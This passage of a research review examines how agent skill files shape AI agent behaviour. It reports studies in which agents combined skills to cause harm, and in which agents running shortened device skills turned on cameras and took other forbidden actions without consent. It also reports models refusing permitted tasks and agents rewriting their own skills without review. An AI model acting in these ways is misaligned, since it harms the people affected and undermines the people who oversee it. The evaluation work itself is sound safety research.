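*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) tested whether agents cause harm when given such combinations of skills. One skill in each pair found possible targets for an action, and the other could carry the action out. With no skill, or only the skill that finds targets, no agent caused harm. With only the skill that acts, 1.4% of attempts ended in harm on average. With both, the average was 33.6% under neutral instructions and 35.9% when the instructions explicitly connected the skills. Rates varied widely between models. With both skills installed, DeepSeek-V4 exceeded 90%, while GPT-5.4 and two versions of Anthropic's Opus had much lower rates, although a reviewer would have read the same files in every case.

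*When Safe Skills Collide* attributes even more of the result to the model. In its control test, models went along with the risky task most often when they had no skills installed, in 17 of 18 trials. The two experiments differ on how much the skills contribute, probably because they used different tasks, but both show that a reviewer who knows only the files cannot predict the result.

### What the model adds

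The model can also make a skill safer than it looks. Sun and colleagues tested how agents with each skill handled requests outside its purpose, including unsafe and impossible ones. On the 140 skills that people also rated, the agents scored 0.916, but the raters had expected 0.554. The raters saw missing prohibitions as a weakness, but the agents often refused unsuitable requests that the skill never mentioned.

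So a reviewer can also overestimate how dangerous a skill is. If the company later moves the skill to a model that refuses less, the reviewer's estimate could become correct without any change to the text.

Sun and colleagues also tried to predict a skill's test results from its text alone, by averaging the scores of similar skills they had already tested. Across six measures, most of them about behaviour, the correlation between predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.67, where 1 would be perfect. It was lowest for predicting whether different models would handle a skill the same way. A more careful reader might do better than this simple method, but would lack the same information. A reviewer also needs tests of behaviour to learn whether an agent follows the instructions in the file.

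### Reading the weights instead

Since so much depends on the model, the obvious alternative is to inspect its weights. Interpretability research tries to do this by studying the numbers a model computes between its input and output. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to check whether those numbers contain particular information, such as whether a statement is true. They can also break the numbers down into features, which are recurring patterns that respond to something recognizable, like a city or a programming error. They can test whether a feature affects the answer by strengthening or suppressing it, and can sometimes trace a chain of features that led to the answer.

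This is evidence about the inside of a model, which a skill file doesn't provide, but it isn't a list of the model's abilities. Researchers see only the features that their chosen inputs activate, so they can miss an ability that nobody thinks to test. The features also leave part of the computation unexplained, and their labels are interpretations that may be wrong or too broad. Most importantly, finding a feature doesn't prove that the model has the related ability. A feature that responds to refunds shows that the model represents the subject, but not that it can find an invoice, calculate the amount and make the payment without a mistake.

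Premise 6 therefore holds for reading, but only for know-how that someone has written down. To find out what else the agent can do, the company still has to give it tasks and watch what it does.

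## Whether agents do what their skills say

A company that has approved the refund skill knows the text requires approval for refunds above 200 euros, but not whether the agent gets that approval. Researchers test this second half of premise 2 with traces, which are step-by-step logs of what an agent read, wrote and ran during a task.

### What it means to use a skill

People who say an agent "uses" a skill may mean that the agent opened the skill file, that its actions matched the steps in the file, that the file caused those actions, or that the file improved the result. Each of the first three can be true without the next.

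Suppose a customer asks for a refund and the agent handles the request without opening its refund skill. It finds the invoice, confirms that she paid, calculates the amount, issues the refund and records the reason. An auditor who compared the trace with the skill's numbered steps would find a close match, because the model learned in training how businesses usually handle refunds. The agent's adherence, meaning how closely its recorded actions match the skill, is high even though the skill had no influence on those actions. The auditor would discover this only when the agent broke a rule that ordinary businesses don't have.

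An agent can also follow a skill closely and do worse as a result. Researchers can measure adherence by comparing the skill's text with a trace of the agent's run, but to measure the skill's causal influence they have to compare runs with the skill to runs without it.

### Opening the file and following its steps

In *OpenSkillEval*, Ying, Ai and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle popular public skills in realistic conditions. They collected 30 skills and generated 677 tasks covering presentations, websites, posters, charts and data reports. They ran ten models in Claude Code, Codex and two other harnesses. To study traces, they put each skill in the folder where the harness looks for skills and gave the agent a task without mentioning the skill, as if the user had downloaded it and forgotten about it.

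Different harnesses record their runs in different formats, so the team first converted all the traces to a common one. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 then split each skill into the steps its author intended, looked for them in the trace, and marked each one as followed, skipped or contradicted. This step-by-step comparison works only for skills with an explicit workflow, so the team limited it to those.

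In a sample of 100 tasks per agent, agents opened the skill in about 48% of cases on average. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models in the test, opened it in about 20%. Adding a sentence to each task that told the agent to use the skill raised the average to 94%, and agents opened the file sooner, after 3.3 steps instead of 4.4. But agents that had read a skill still skipped some of its steps and sometimes did things that conflicted with it.

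The step labels may be unreliable because one of the models under test assigned them. Four researchers checked a sample of the automatic scores and rejected only about 6%, but those scores were for finished work, not individual steps. The count of opened files doesn't have this problem, since it depends only on whether a trace contains the command that opens SKILL.md.

Failing to open a skill matters most when the skill contains a restriction. A model that already knows how to issue refunds has little reason to look for instructions, so it may never see the rule against paying a third party's account. A one-sentence reminder helps a great deal, but if the agent opens the skill 94% of the time and handles 1,000 refunds a month, it would still process about 60 without reading the rule.

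### Why SkillsBench found less of a problem

Li and colleagues concluded from SkillsBench that finding and opening the skill is usually not the bottleneck for agents. That is hard to reconcile with a rate of 48%. Differences between harnesses can't fully explain the discrepancy, because both teams used Claude Code.

The agents in OpenSkillEval may not have needed the skills. Without them, they averaged 4.04 out of 5 for presentations, 3.95 for posters and 4.65 for websites. Skills raised the scores for charts and reports by less than 0.04 points on average. In SkillsBench, by contrast, agents without skills failed about two thirds of the time.

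The behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6 fits this explanation. Even when told to use the skills, it opened the chart and report skills less than half the time, but it opened the presentation skills in more than 95% of cases. Presentations were also where a good skill helped, with the best one raising the average score from 4.04 to 4.27. Ying and colleagues suggest that the model consults a skill when it predicts that the skill will help, and they note that it spent longer analysing the task before opening the file.

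Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and this probably contributed too. A skill can't make much difference to a task if agents tend not to open it, so this filter would have removed many of the cases in which discovery failed. Li and colleagues also used skills written for each task, which are easier to recognize as relevant than a general skill for making posters.

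Nobody has settled the question by varying only how well agents can do a task unaided. If the explanation is right, both results can be true. A company should then expect its agent to skip the skill on routine work, which staff are also least likely to check.

### Rescued and harmed tasks

Following a skill can make the result worse. One of the presentation skills in OpenSkillEval, frontend-slides, sets strict limits on how much each slide may contain. With it, the average design score rose from 3.20 to 3.52, but the score for completeness and accuracy fell from 4.54 to 4.24. This was partly because agents followed the limits closely, so those with a lot of source material left some of it out.

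In *Skill Following*, Cho and Park (2026) measured whether skills help on the tasks where agents retrieve them. They gave 17 models short programming and mathematics problems, once with a tool for searching a small library of skills and once without it, and kept the rest of the prompt and the settings the same. The coding library had nine skills for standard techniques, such as binary search. The model decided whether to search, and each search put the full text of the three best matches into its context, so the model never had to open a file separately.

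For each task, let y⁺ be 1 if the answer was correct in the run with the library and 0 if it was wrong, and let y⁻ be the same for the run without it. If the model retrieved a skill on n tasks, the effect on those tasks is

E = (1/n) · Σ (y⁺ − y⁻) = (b − c) / n

b is the number of rescued tasks, which the model got wrong without the library and right with it, and c is the number of harmed tasks, where the reverse happened. Tasks with the same result both times add nothing to the sum. E is therefore the gain, A − U, restricted to tasks where the agent retrieved a skill.

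A more common measure uses only the runs with the library and subtracts the score on tasks where the model retrieved nothing from the score on tasks where it retrieved a skill. The trouble is that these are different tasks, chosen by the model, and one group may be easier. An invented example with 100 tasks shows how badly this can mislead:

| | 60 tasks with a retrieved skill | 40 tasks without one |
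|---|---|---|
| Correct when the library was available | 48 (80%) | 20 (50%) |
| Correct when it was not | 54 (90%) | 20 (50%) |

The common measure gives 80% − 50% = +30 percentage points, which looks like a large benefit. But the model would have solved 54 of the 60 tasks anyway. Suppose the skills rescued three tasks and harmed nine. Then 54 + 3 − 9 = 48, and

E = (3 − 9) / 60 = −10 percentage points.

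The two figures differ because the model retrieved skills on tasks that were already easier for it. The difference in ease was 90% − 50% = 40 points. In general, the common measure equals this difference, plus E, minus any effect on the tasks where the model retrieved nothing. Here, that is 40 − 10 − 0 = 30 points.

Real results had the same pattern. Thirteen of the models retrieved skills often enough to compare the two measures on four sets of coding tasks, giving 52 comparisons. The two measures had opposite signs in 17 of them. The common measure made a harmful effect look beneficial in ten cases and a beneficial effect look harmful in seven. On one set, DeepSeek-V3.2 appeared to gain 46.2 points from retrieval, but on the 78 tasks where it retrieved a skill, retrieval rescued one and harmed 19, so E was −23.1. On another, Qwen3-235B appeared to lose 7.0 points, but retrieval rescued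 13 of 71 tasks and harmed two, so E was +15.5.

### How much of the effect came from the text

A negative effect doesn't prove that the skill's instructions were bad, or even that the model followed them. Cho and Park tested this with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-lite, two models that retrieval often harmed, by replacing the skills with irrelevant ones, corrupted ones or meaningless filler. E stayed negative every time. It was −15.9 for DeepSeek and −17.9 for Gemini with the real skills, compared with −15.1 and −15.4 with irrelevant ones.

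In another control, the search tool was available but returned nothing. DeepSeek's overall score was 10.0 points lower than without the tool, and Gemini's was 15.4 points lower. With the normal library, the drops were 15.8 and 17.9 points. The differences are rough because the team used different samples of tasks for some of these conditions, but most of the drop seems to have come from having a search tool at all, rather than from what the skills contained.

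The model GPT-5.5 then read the retrieved skills and the final answers, without being told which answers were correct. In 58 of the 85 harmed cases from these two models, it found no sign that the answer had used the skill. The same was true of nine of the 13 rescued cases. The models' output varies somewhat from run to run, so some of these tasks probably changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, by chance. People who relabelled 50 of the harmed cases agreed with GPT-5.5 on whether the answer had engaged with the skill in 84% of cases, but agreed on the more detailed labels in only 52%.

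Whether an agent consults its skills also depends heavily on the model, and the choice doesn't always match what the task needs. DeepSeek retrieved a skill on 97% of the tasks in three sets of short programming problems, even though retrieval harmed more tasks than it rescued. On the first of those sets, four other models with the same prompt and tool retrieved nothing.

These findings don't show that skills generally do harm. Many of the 17 models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the skills covered textbook techniques that the models largely knew. A skill containing a firm's own approval limits adds more to what a model knows. Cho and Park also limit their findings to short tasks that a model answers in one go. Other skills can still be tested by the same method, which compares results on the same task with and without the skill and counts only the tasks where the agent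 retrieved it.

### Comparing two traces of the same task

Final results leave out most of what an agent does. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026; not the Zhou who wrote the earlier review) compared traces of Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing 49 software tasks, once with a skill meant for the task and once without it.

Their program first converts each trace into a series of events, such as reading a file, writing one or running a command. It groups these into phases, from getting oriented to finishing up, and lines up the phases of the two runs. Within each phase, it pairs stretches of work in which the agent gave similar reasons for its actions. It records a difference wherever the paired stretches involve different files, content or outcomes, or where only one run contains the action. A separate pass looks for files that the agent wrote only when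 it had the skill. Fixed rules then sort the differences into five patterns, and one difference can count towards several.

| Pattern | What the agent does when it has the skill | Average per task |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-case prompting | Adds a check for an unusual case that the skill mentions | 3.80 |
| Surface anchoring | Copies text from the skill that doesn't suit the project | 3.76 |
| Concept bleed | Adds material that nobody asked for | 2.02 |
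| Redundant exploration | Does extra work and arrives at the same result | 0.86 |
| Procedural scaffolding | Takes a step from the skill that it would otherwise omit | 0.22 |

The average share of tests passed rose by only 0.3 percentage points, and on 45 of the 49 tasks it didn't change at all. The skills had more effect than those scores suggest, since the program found 696 differences between the paired traces and 522 instances of the five patterns. Much of the mismatch arises because on 37 of the tasks the model passed at least 90% of the tests without help, so a skill could change how the agent worked but could hardly improve the score.

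Comparing runs with and without a skill also shows when an agent's work matches the skill only by coincidence. In one task about writing prompts, both agents wrote the same six prompt files, evaluation script and tests. Someone who saw only the run with the skill might have credited the skill with all of that work.

But the agent with the skill stopped soon after its tests ran, while the agent without it kept checking and rerunning its script. The share of tests passed fell from 100% without the skill to 80% with it, the only drop in the study. Zhou and colleagues think the agent treated the skill's last step, committing and documenting the work, as a signal to stop. None of the nine differences in this task matched any of the five patterns, so the automatic classification missed this case.

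The patterns also don't reliably show whether a change was good. The rules classify surface anchoring as harmful, but the task with the largest improvement, 18.2 points, had ten instances of it. The agent there had copied a template for safer command-line scripts almost word for word, and some of what it copied was correct. No human reviewers have checked the classifications.

A more basic weakness is that the team ran each task only once per condition. A model's output varies, so two runs without a skill would also differ, and the team did not measure by how much. In one task, the two agents searched the project differently but produced much the same code, and the difference in searching could easily be ordinary variation. The 696 differences therefore include both the skills' influence and an unknown amount of noise. To separate the two, the team would need to compare several runs without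 the skill to each other.

OpenSkillEval offers evidence that skills influence agents, without relying on single pairs. Ying and colleagues compared whole groups of posters using a score that rises with the number of distinct visual styles in a group. For all four poster skills, the posters made with the skill were more alike than those made without one. The size of a skill's influence on a particular run is still hard to establish.

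### Turning prose into code

If models skip written steps, a program can control the steps instead. *SIGIL* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) describes a compiler that turns skills into such programs automatically. Its main example is a public skill for complying with HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Before sending patient data to another company, the agent has to check that the company has signed the required agreement. An agent that reads this rule as prose can forget it. In the compiled version, the model judges whether a message contains patient data, and the program looks up the agreement and can't reach the sending step unless the agreement is valid.

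To compile a skill, a language model first extracts every requirement, noting the source passage and whether the action is required, optional or forbidden. A model then checks for omissions. Next, the model arranges the requirements into a graph of operations, which the compiler tests for consistency and sends back for repair if necessary. Fixed rules then translate the graph into a program without using a model. Wherever the skill calls for judgement, the program calls a model and continues with its answer.

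The team tested 11 public compliance skills with three tasks each, and ran every task three times. GPT-5 drafted a list of each skill's requirements and the order in which they had to be met, and experts corrected it. GPT-5 then judged what share of the applicable requirements each run had met. When agents worked from the original SKILL.md, the four models tested, including Claude Opus 5 (released in July 2026), averaged between 26.2% and 54.0%. When agents used programs that Claude Opus 5 had compiled from the skills, all four models scored 100%. When two other models did the compiling, the averages were between 96.4% and 100%.

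Rewording the skills helped much less. An optimizer that rewrote them over 45 trials to improve adherence raised GPT-4o's average from 32.6% to only 37.2%. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, often stopped before the end of a written procedure. With the compiled version, it finished and used about twice as many tokens.

The perfect score needs some qualification. The judge could see the compiled program's structure as well as the trace, so it knew which version it was assessing. The agents with written skills ran in a simple loop, and a commercial harness might have done better. Each combination of model and version also had only 99 runs. Even if all 99 were independent, a perfect result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 3% per run, which is high for a system that sends out medical records.

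Compiling a skill into a program doesn't enforce everything the skill requires. On average, Claude Opus 5 built 83.7% of a skill's mandatory requirements into the program's structure, and the other two compiling models built in 81.1% and 72.3%. Most of the rest stayed as written instructions, which a model could still ignore, and one compiler left out 2.5% altogether. Some built-in requirements guarantee only that the program will ask the model a question. If the model wrongly answers that a message contains no patient data, the program can follow every step correctly and still send the data to the wrong company.

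An agent that has a compiled skill among its tools still has to decide to call it, as it would with an ordinary script. Dantanarayana and colleagues saw this when they gave compiled skills to OpenHands agents for the SkillsBench tasks. Scores improved with all four models, but Claude Opus 5 tended to delegate a whole procedure to the skill, while GPT-4o and GLM-5.2 sometimes called the skill piece by piece. A company can avoid this problem by starting the program itself whenever a refund request arrives, so the model doesn't have to choose it.

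Compiling a skill into code therefore closes much of the gap between text and behaviour, but SKILL.md then no longer controls the agent directly. A reviewer who approves the prose also has to check that the program preserves it. The compiler helps by linking each requirement to its source passage, but its consistency checks can't prove that the model interpreted the passage correctly, as the team acknowledges.

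### What an auditor may claim

An auditor of the refund agent could make each of the following claims, but needs different evidence for each.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The skill requires approval above 200 euros | The text |
| The script subtracts earlier refunds whenever it runs | The code, with tests |
| The agent read APPROVALS.md before it paid this refund | The trace of that run |
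| The agent usually gets approval for large refunds | Traces of many large refunds, including those where it never opened the skill |
| The agent gets approval because of the skill | Repeated runs of the same requests with and without the skill |
| The skill makes refunds more accurate | Correct amounts to compare with the results of those runs |
| The agent cannot pay a large refund without approval | A limit in the payment tool, and a test that nothing gets around it |

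The auditor can describe the rules from the text alone and identify what they omit. That is enough to reject a skill that contains a bad rule, but not to promise that the agent will obey a good one. The weak version of premise 2, that the text shows what the file contributes, holds only for runs in which the agent opens the file and acts on it. The strong version, that the text shows what the agent will do, is false for the agents in these studies.

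Traces show only how one model in one harness handled the requests that happened to arrive, so a company that switches models has to collect them again. For an important rule, the auditor should choose which traces to examine, because a random sample of 100 refunds might include only two above 200 euros. It would be better to review every large refund, or to send the agent invented requests for 199, 201 and 2,000 euros and watch what it does.

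## Editing a skill to change behaviour

If the company decides that refunds of up to 300 euros need no approval, someone can change one number in the refund skill. The model needs no retraining, and the edit applies the next time an agent opens the skill. Anyone who keeps the old version can restore it, and the version history usually records who made the change.

Premise 3, however, also requires that after the file is changed, the agent applies the new limit and otherwise behaves as before. It has to do so even for customers whose messages nobody used in testing, and continue to do so after the company switches to a newer model.

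### Whether agents follow an added rule

*Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the histories of 3,159 public skills and looked for rules that maintainers had added, such as an instruction to run a particular command. For each of 396 rules, a language model wrote a user request that needed the rule but didn't mention it. The team gave models the request with the old and the new version of the skill, and a program checked whether the answer contained the required command or path.

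In one case, the maintainer of a note-taking skill added an instruction to read an index file. None of 80 answers from 16 models mentioned that file with the old version of the skill, but 43 did with the new one. Across all rules tested on these 16 models, compliance rose by an average of 41 percentage points. Most of the gain came from rules that named a command or path missing from the old skill, so edits worked best when they supplied something the model could not have guessed.

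When agents decided for themselves whether to open a skill, the effect was smaller: four such agents tested in a sandbox showed about half the gain on average. That fits the earlier finding that agents often leave skills unopened. The finished work improved less than compliance did. People judged the work of three agents without knowing which version of the skill had produced it, and correctness rose by 10 points on average.

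Older and newer generations of models gained about equally from added rules, which is encouraging for a company that plans to upgrade. The evidence is weaker for prohibitions, such as "never pay a third party", than for instructions such as "run this command", because the automatic check needed a specific piece of text to look for. Prohibitions made up 22% of the rules that passed the team's filter, compared with 32% of those it rejected.

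### Side effects on other tasks

A skill usually serves many kinds of task, and an edit meant for one of them can change the others. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillFocus*, built this concern into a method for revising skills automatically. The method finds the requirement behind the most failures, such as checking which cells of a spreadsheet are full before writing to it, and has GPT-5.4 revise the skill to handle it better. It then tests the whole revised skill, S′, against the current one, S, on two sets of tasks. For each set X, the average change is

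Δ(X) = (1/|X|) · Σ [score with S′ − score with S]

The method keeps the revision only if Δ is positive on both sets. The editing model receives records of the agent's work on only one of the sets. The improvements carried over to tasks kept out of the whole process, where the agent averaged 70.7% across four benchmarks with the final skills, 54.0% with skills written in one go and 42.1% with no skill. EvoSkill, a system described in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026), similarly keeps a revised skill only if it does better on held-out tasks.

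An average score can still hide a serious loss. A revision that fixes ten tasks and breaks three passes the test, even if one of the three is refusing a payment to a stranger's account. And if no customer in the test set asks for such a payment, removing the prohibition can't lower the score.

### The camera skill that lost its consent rule

*Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (Zhan, Ma and Haddadi, 2026) examines this problem in skills for household devices. Its main example is a 40-clause skill for an agent that controls indoor cameras. Some clauses explain how to operate a camera, including which command turns it on and how to specify the phone that receives the video. Others require that the person asking be a camera administrator, that everyone on the household's list have given consent within the last 90 days and not withdrawn it, and that the agent confirm from the camera's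 own state that the video is going to the right phone.

Suppose the owner upgrades to a stronger model that already knows how to operate the camera. A maintainer who wants a shorter file deletes the explanation of the command, runs the benchmark and sees no drop in the score. They then delete the consent rule, and the score still doesn't drop, because everyone has consented in every benchmark task. The score therefore can't distinguish removing redundant advice from removing a safeguard.

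Zhan and colleagues call this mismatch the support gap. If every test meets a condition, two skills can produce identical results on all the tests and still differ completely when the condition is not met. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't reveal the difference.

The experiment measured the effect using twelve skills for devices such as door locks, microphones and water heaters, and four models. A program tried deleting each skill's clauses one at a time, and kept a deletion if the agent's completion rate on permitted tasks stayed within 10 percentage points. The program repeated this for each model, producing 48 shortened skills. Depending on the model, it deleted between 94.5% and 97.9% of the clauses, and 31 of the 48 skills had no clauses left.

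The team then wrote four versions of a request for each skill. All four asked for the same action on the same device, but one was permitted and each of the others changed a single fact that made the action forbidden. In the camera example, the person asking had lost the administrator role, or a resident had withdrawn consent six days earlier, or the person had acknowledged only an outdated version of the camera policy. A shortened skill had to meet two requirements:

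completion with the shortened skill ≥ completion with the full skill − 10 points

forbidden actions carried out = 0

All the shortened skills met the first requirement. The table gives the number of forbidden actions each model carried out in 108 attempts.

| Model | Full skill | Shortened skill | Shortened skill with conditions restored as text | Shortened skill with conditions checked by software |
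|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 36 | 108 | 28 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 (27B) | 2 | 56 | 1 | 0 |

Shortening the skills raised the total from 38 to 265 out of 432. For the living-room camera, the count rose from 0 to 18 out of 36. Gemma's shortened camera skill had no clauses left, and Gemma turned on the camera in all nine forbidden cases when using it. In a test with a real camera, forbidden requests also reached the device when GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemma used their shortened skills.

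In the last column, a program between the model and the device checks the conditions and blocks any action that fails them. It stopped every forbidden action, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 27 of 36 permitted tasks, compared with 34 when it had the full skill. The model itself refused the other nine, and the program blocked no permitted tasks. A version that combined the check with written responsibilities met both requirements for all four models, though it would have failed if GPT-5.6 Sol had refused one more task.

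All the devices except the camera were simulated. Zhan and colleagues tested four models as they were, rather than one agent before and after an upgrade, so the experiment didn't include the upgrade that might lead someone to shorten a skill. Their program also cut more than most people would, because it deleted anything the tests didn't protect.

Human maintainers seem to delete far less. In the skill histories that Gao and colleagues studied, the only content maintainers often removed was licences and authorship claims. Fewer than 2% of the changes examined affected instructions on dealing with users, which include requests for consent. However, that sample excluded the largest rewrites of locally written skills, where a rule could most easily disappear. For now, software that automatically shortens skills to save tokens is probably the greater danger.

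### An ability and its limits in the same file

The models could mostly operate the devices without the camera skill, which mattered chiefly for the limits it contained. Deleting its text removed many of those limits but left the models' ability in place. The case for skills as a safety measure usually assumes instead that a skill is a source of ability, so that removing text leaves the agent able to do less.

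The refund skill has the same structure. A capable model with access to the payment tool could probably issue a refund without the numbered steps, but the skill is its only source for the company's approval limit. If the company deletes the skill to stop refunds, the agent may still issue them but no longer ask anyone first.

Better models need fewer instructions on how to do things, so more of each skill file becomes redundant. But a model can't work out from its training whether a particular resident agreed to be filmed this month. Over time, the useful part of many skills may be mostly permissions and local rules. Anyone who edits such a file needs to identify these conditions first, then test the edited skill with requests that violate them. If breaking a condition would do serious harm, the company should also enforce it in the tool, where an edit to the skill can't remove it.

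### What repeated rewriting does to a skill

A maintainer may also ask a model to improve a skill. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, tested what happens when nobody checks the result. Six models each took skills written by human experts and rewrote them thirty times in a row. The researchers told the models to identify problems and improve the text, but gave them no tasks to try and no scores. Each model then did tasks with its own rewritten skills.

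The skills got worse with rewriting. On SkillsBench, the average pass rate fell by 7.1 points after one rewrite and from 40.2% to 25.7% after thirty. On a set of logic questions, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.4%, the same as without a skill. On medical calculations, the rewritten skills were slightly worse than having no skill.

To find out what the rewriting had lost, Guo and colleagues asked each model to write ten skills on every topic from a one-sentence description, without seeing the expert's version. These samples show the model's prior, meaning what it would write about the topic anyway. The team split the expert skills into items such as paragraphs and list entries, and a language model judged which items appeared in the samples and which survived the rewriting.

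After thirty rewrites, 84.2% of the items found in all ten samples remained, compared with only 23.1% of the items found in none. Two other models judged a subset of the skills and also found a large gap. Rewriting had made each skill more like what the model would have written without the expert. In the refund skill, "confirm that the customer paid" would probably remain, but the 200-euro limit could be lost.

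Of the items lost when the skills were rewritten, those from outside the model's prior were more useful. Restoring them raised the SkillsBench pass rate from 25.7% to 34.5%, while restoring the other lost items raised it to only 30.1%.

They also ran the test in reverse, deleting up to a quarter of the text from the original skills. The pass rate fell by 4.6 points when they deleted items outside the model's prior and rose by 0.6 points when they deleted a similar number of words from the other items. This experiment used only two models and ran each task once. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna, had a standard deviation of 3.9 points between full runs with the same skill, so the deletion result alone would be weak evidence. The restoration result is firmer because it held up when the team repeated the runs with the same two models.

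The results closest to the refund skill come from written policies for customer-service agents at an airline and a shop. With the original policies, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 64.0% of the tasks correctly and GPT-6.1 Sol 72.6%. After thirty rewrites of the policies, the scores fell to 25.6% and 18.9%. Restoring the lost policy items that the models would not have assumed by default raised the scores to 48.2% and 37.8%, while restoring the other lost items didn't help.

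Thirty unchecked rewrites is an extreme case, but most of the models did worse after just one. These experiments also detect a lost rule only if some task depends on it. A consent rule outside a model's prior could disappear in the first rewrite without changing the score, as happened in the shortened camera skills.

### Agents that edit their own skills

Some agents now rewrite their skills as part of their ordinary work. Guo and colleagues note that one of them, Hermes Agent, does not test these changes by default. Others have some protection, such as *SkillClaw* (2026), which revises skills using records of agents' sessions. It tells its editing model to preserve a skill's existing structure and to check whether the skill caused the failure. If the agent failed because it ignored correct information, the editing model must leave that information in place. This is sensible, since rewriting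 APPROVALS.md would not help an agent that never opened it. But the editing model may not follow these instructions, which are also written prose.

A version history lets the company restore a deleted consent rule word for word, but someone still has to notice that the rule is missing. The history is also less useful for finding a responsible person when agents make the edits. *Agent Skill Evolution* found that over a third of the commits that revised skills carried the signature of an AI agent or a bot. The true share could be higher, because an agent can commit changes under a person's name without leaving a signature.

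With an approval step, a person must accept each change before any agent uses it. That person sees the deleted lines next to the new ones, which makes a missing rule easier to spot than in the finished file. None of the studies discussed here directly measured whether people read these changes, and the signatures in *Agent Skill Evolution* show who wrote a change but not who read it. Hong and colleagues found that common defects in skills seldom disappeared over successive versions. This suggests that people may not be reading the changes, although the reviewers, if there were any, may have seen the defects and not minded them.

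Asking a second model to review the changes may not help much. On average, 82% of the SkillsBench items outside one model's prior were also outside another's, so two models are likely to undervalue the same lines. Guo and colleagues marked the lines outside a model's prior in the original skills and added a note telling the agent to follow them as written, which raised the SkillsBench pass rate by 4.8 points on average. The same marks could help a human reviewer decide which deletions to question, though the team did not test this.

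### Editing facts in the weights

Researchers have also tried to make small, precise edits to a model's weights. The best-known early method, ROME (2022), treats a middle layer of the model as a kind of lookup table and changes one weight matrix so that, for example, the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. MEMIT, from the same group, spreads changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

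*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that the usual tests of such methods made the task too easy by feeding the model parts of the correct answer as it wrote. When models had to answer questions unaided, the success rate fell from about 97% to under 40%, and the methods failed badly after 1,000 edits in a row. These edits also change single facts, such as where a building stands, whereas a skill edit can change a whole procedure. Removing an ability from the weights is a different problem, called unlearning.

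Edits to skills and to weights can both have side effects that a narrow test misses. Developers can undo either if they keep a copy of the earlier version. But a reviewer can read which rule an edit deleted only if the edit was to a skill.

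## How much ability remains when the skill is withheld

Suppose the company wants its agent to stop issuing refunds, so it deletes every copy of the refund skill. (Finding every copy is a separate problem.) The agent then has only the model's weights and its ordinary tools. The strong version of premise 4 requires its success rate to drop close to zero, while the weak version requires a drop only to U, the unaided score. The practical value of deletion therefore depends on how high U is.

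### How much of the SkillsBench score survives

In SkillsBench, Li and colleagues measured average pass rates of 50.5% with skills and 33.9% without them. Dividing the unaided score, U, by the aided score, A, gives the share of performance that remains without the skills, which is 33.9 / 50.5, or about 67%. This share varies widely within the benchmark, and the table includes the highest and lowest values among the 18 combinations of model and harness and among the eight subject areas.

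| | Without skills (U) | With skills (A) | Share that survives (U / A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations and tasks | 33.9% | 50.5% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash in OpenHands | 41.1% | 48.2% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 77% |
| GLM 5.1 in OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | 56% |
| MiniMax M2.7 in OpenHands | 18.1% | 34.9% | 52% |
| Mathematics and operations research | 45.7% | 55.4% | 82% |
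| Cybersecurity | 29.5% | 48.4% | 61% |
| Media and content production | 23.3% | 47.4% | 49% |

No combination of model and harness lost even half of its aided score. On these averages, the strong version of premise 4 is false.

Deleting skills can still remove almost all of an agent's ability on particular tasks. Of the seven cybersecurity tasks, agents passed one on detecting intrusions in 81.5% of runs with skills and in none without them. They passed another, on auditing a program's dependencies, in 61.1% of runs with skills and 1.9% without. These two tasks account for the entire cybersecurity gain. On the other five, the pass rate averaged about 41% without skills and 39% with them, so deleting the skills would not have reduced ability on average. Seven tasks are too few for general claims about cybersecurity, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and most of these involve defence rather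 than attack.

The average of 67% is probably too low for ordinary skills, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which the skill had no effect. On those tasks, agents would have scored nearly as high without the skill as with it.

### Software skills with almost no gain

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with 98 public software-engineering skills. A model wrote ten programming assignments for each, based on the skill's stated purpose. Four combinations of model and harness attempted every assignment once with the skill and once without it. When the skill was provided, the harness loaded its full text at the start, so the results didn't depend on whether the agent chose to open it.

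Agents passed 76.9% of the checks with the skills and 76.6% without them, so they kept more than 99% of their score when the skills were withheld. Ninety-two of the 98 skills had no statistically significant effect, four raised the score and two lowered it. The most helpful skill, which covers Viper, a library for handling a program's settings, raised the score from 59.6% to 77.3%, but even it wasn't essential. In half of the runs without it, agents never added the library and wrote their own code to load the settings.

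These results may overstate how much the models knew. Each assignment listed the requirements for the finished work, which may have told agents much of what the skill would have. With one run per condition and only ten assignments per skill, the test could also have missed a modest effect.

A gain of zero is also ambiguous. In 2,711 of the 3,920 pairs of runs, the result was the same with and without the skill. In 1,313 of these pairs, both runs passed every check, so the agent didn't need the skill. In the other 1,398, both runs passed the same incomplete set of checks, so the agent couldn't do the whole assignment with or without the skill.

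### Internalized, working and uncovered skills

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gain*, developed a method for telling these cases apart. They wanted to know when a registry can "retire" a skill, meaning stop offering it to a particular model because the model no longer needs it. (They are a different team from the Wangs who wrote *Agent Skill Evolution* and *SkillFocus*.)

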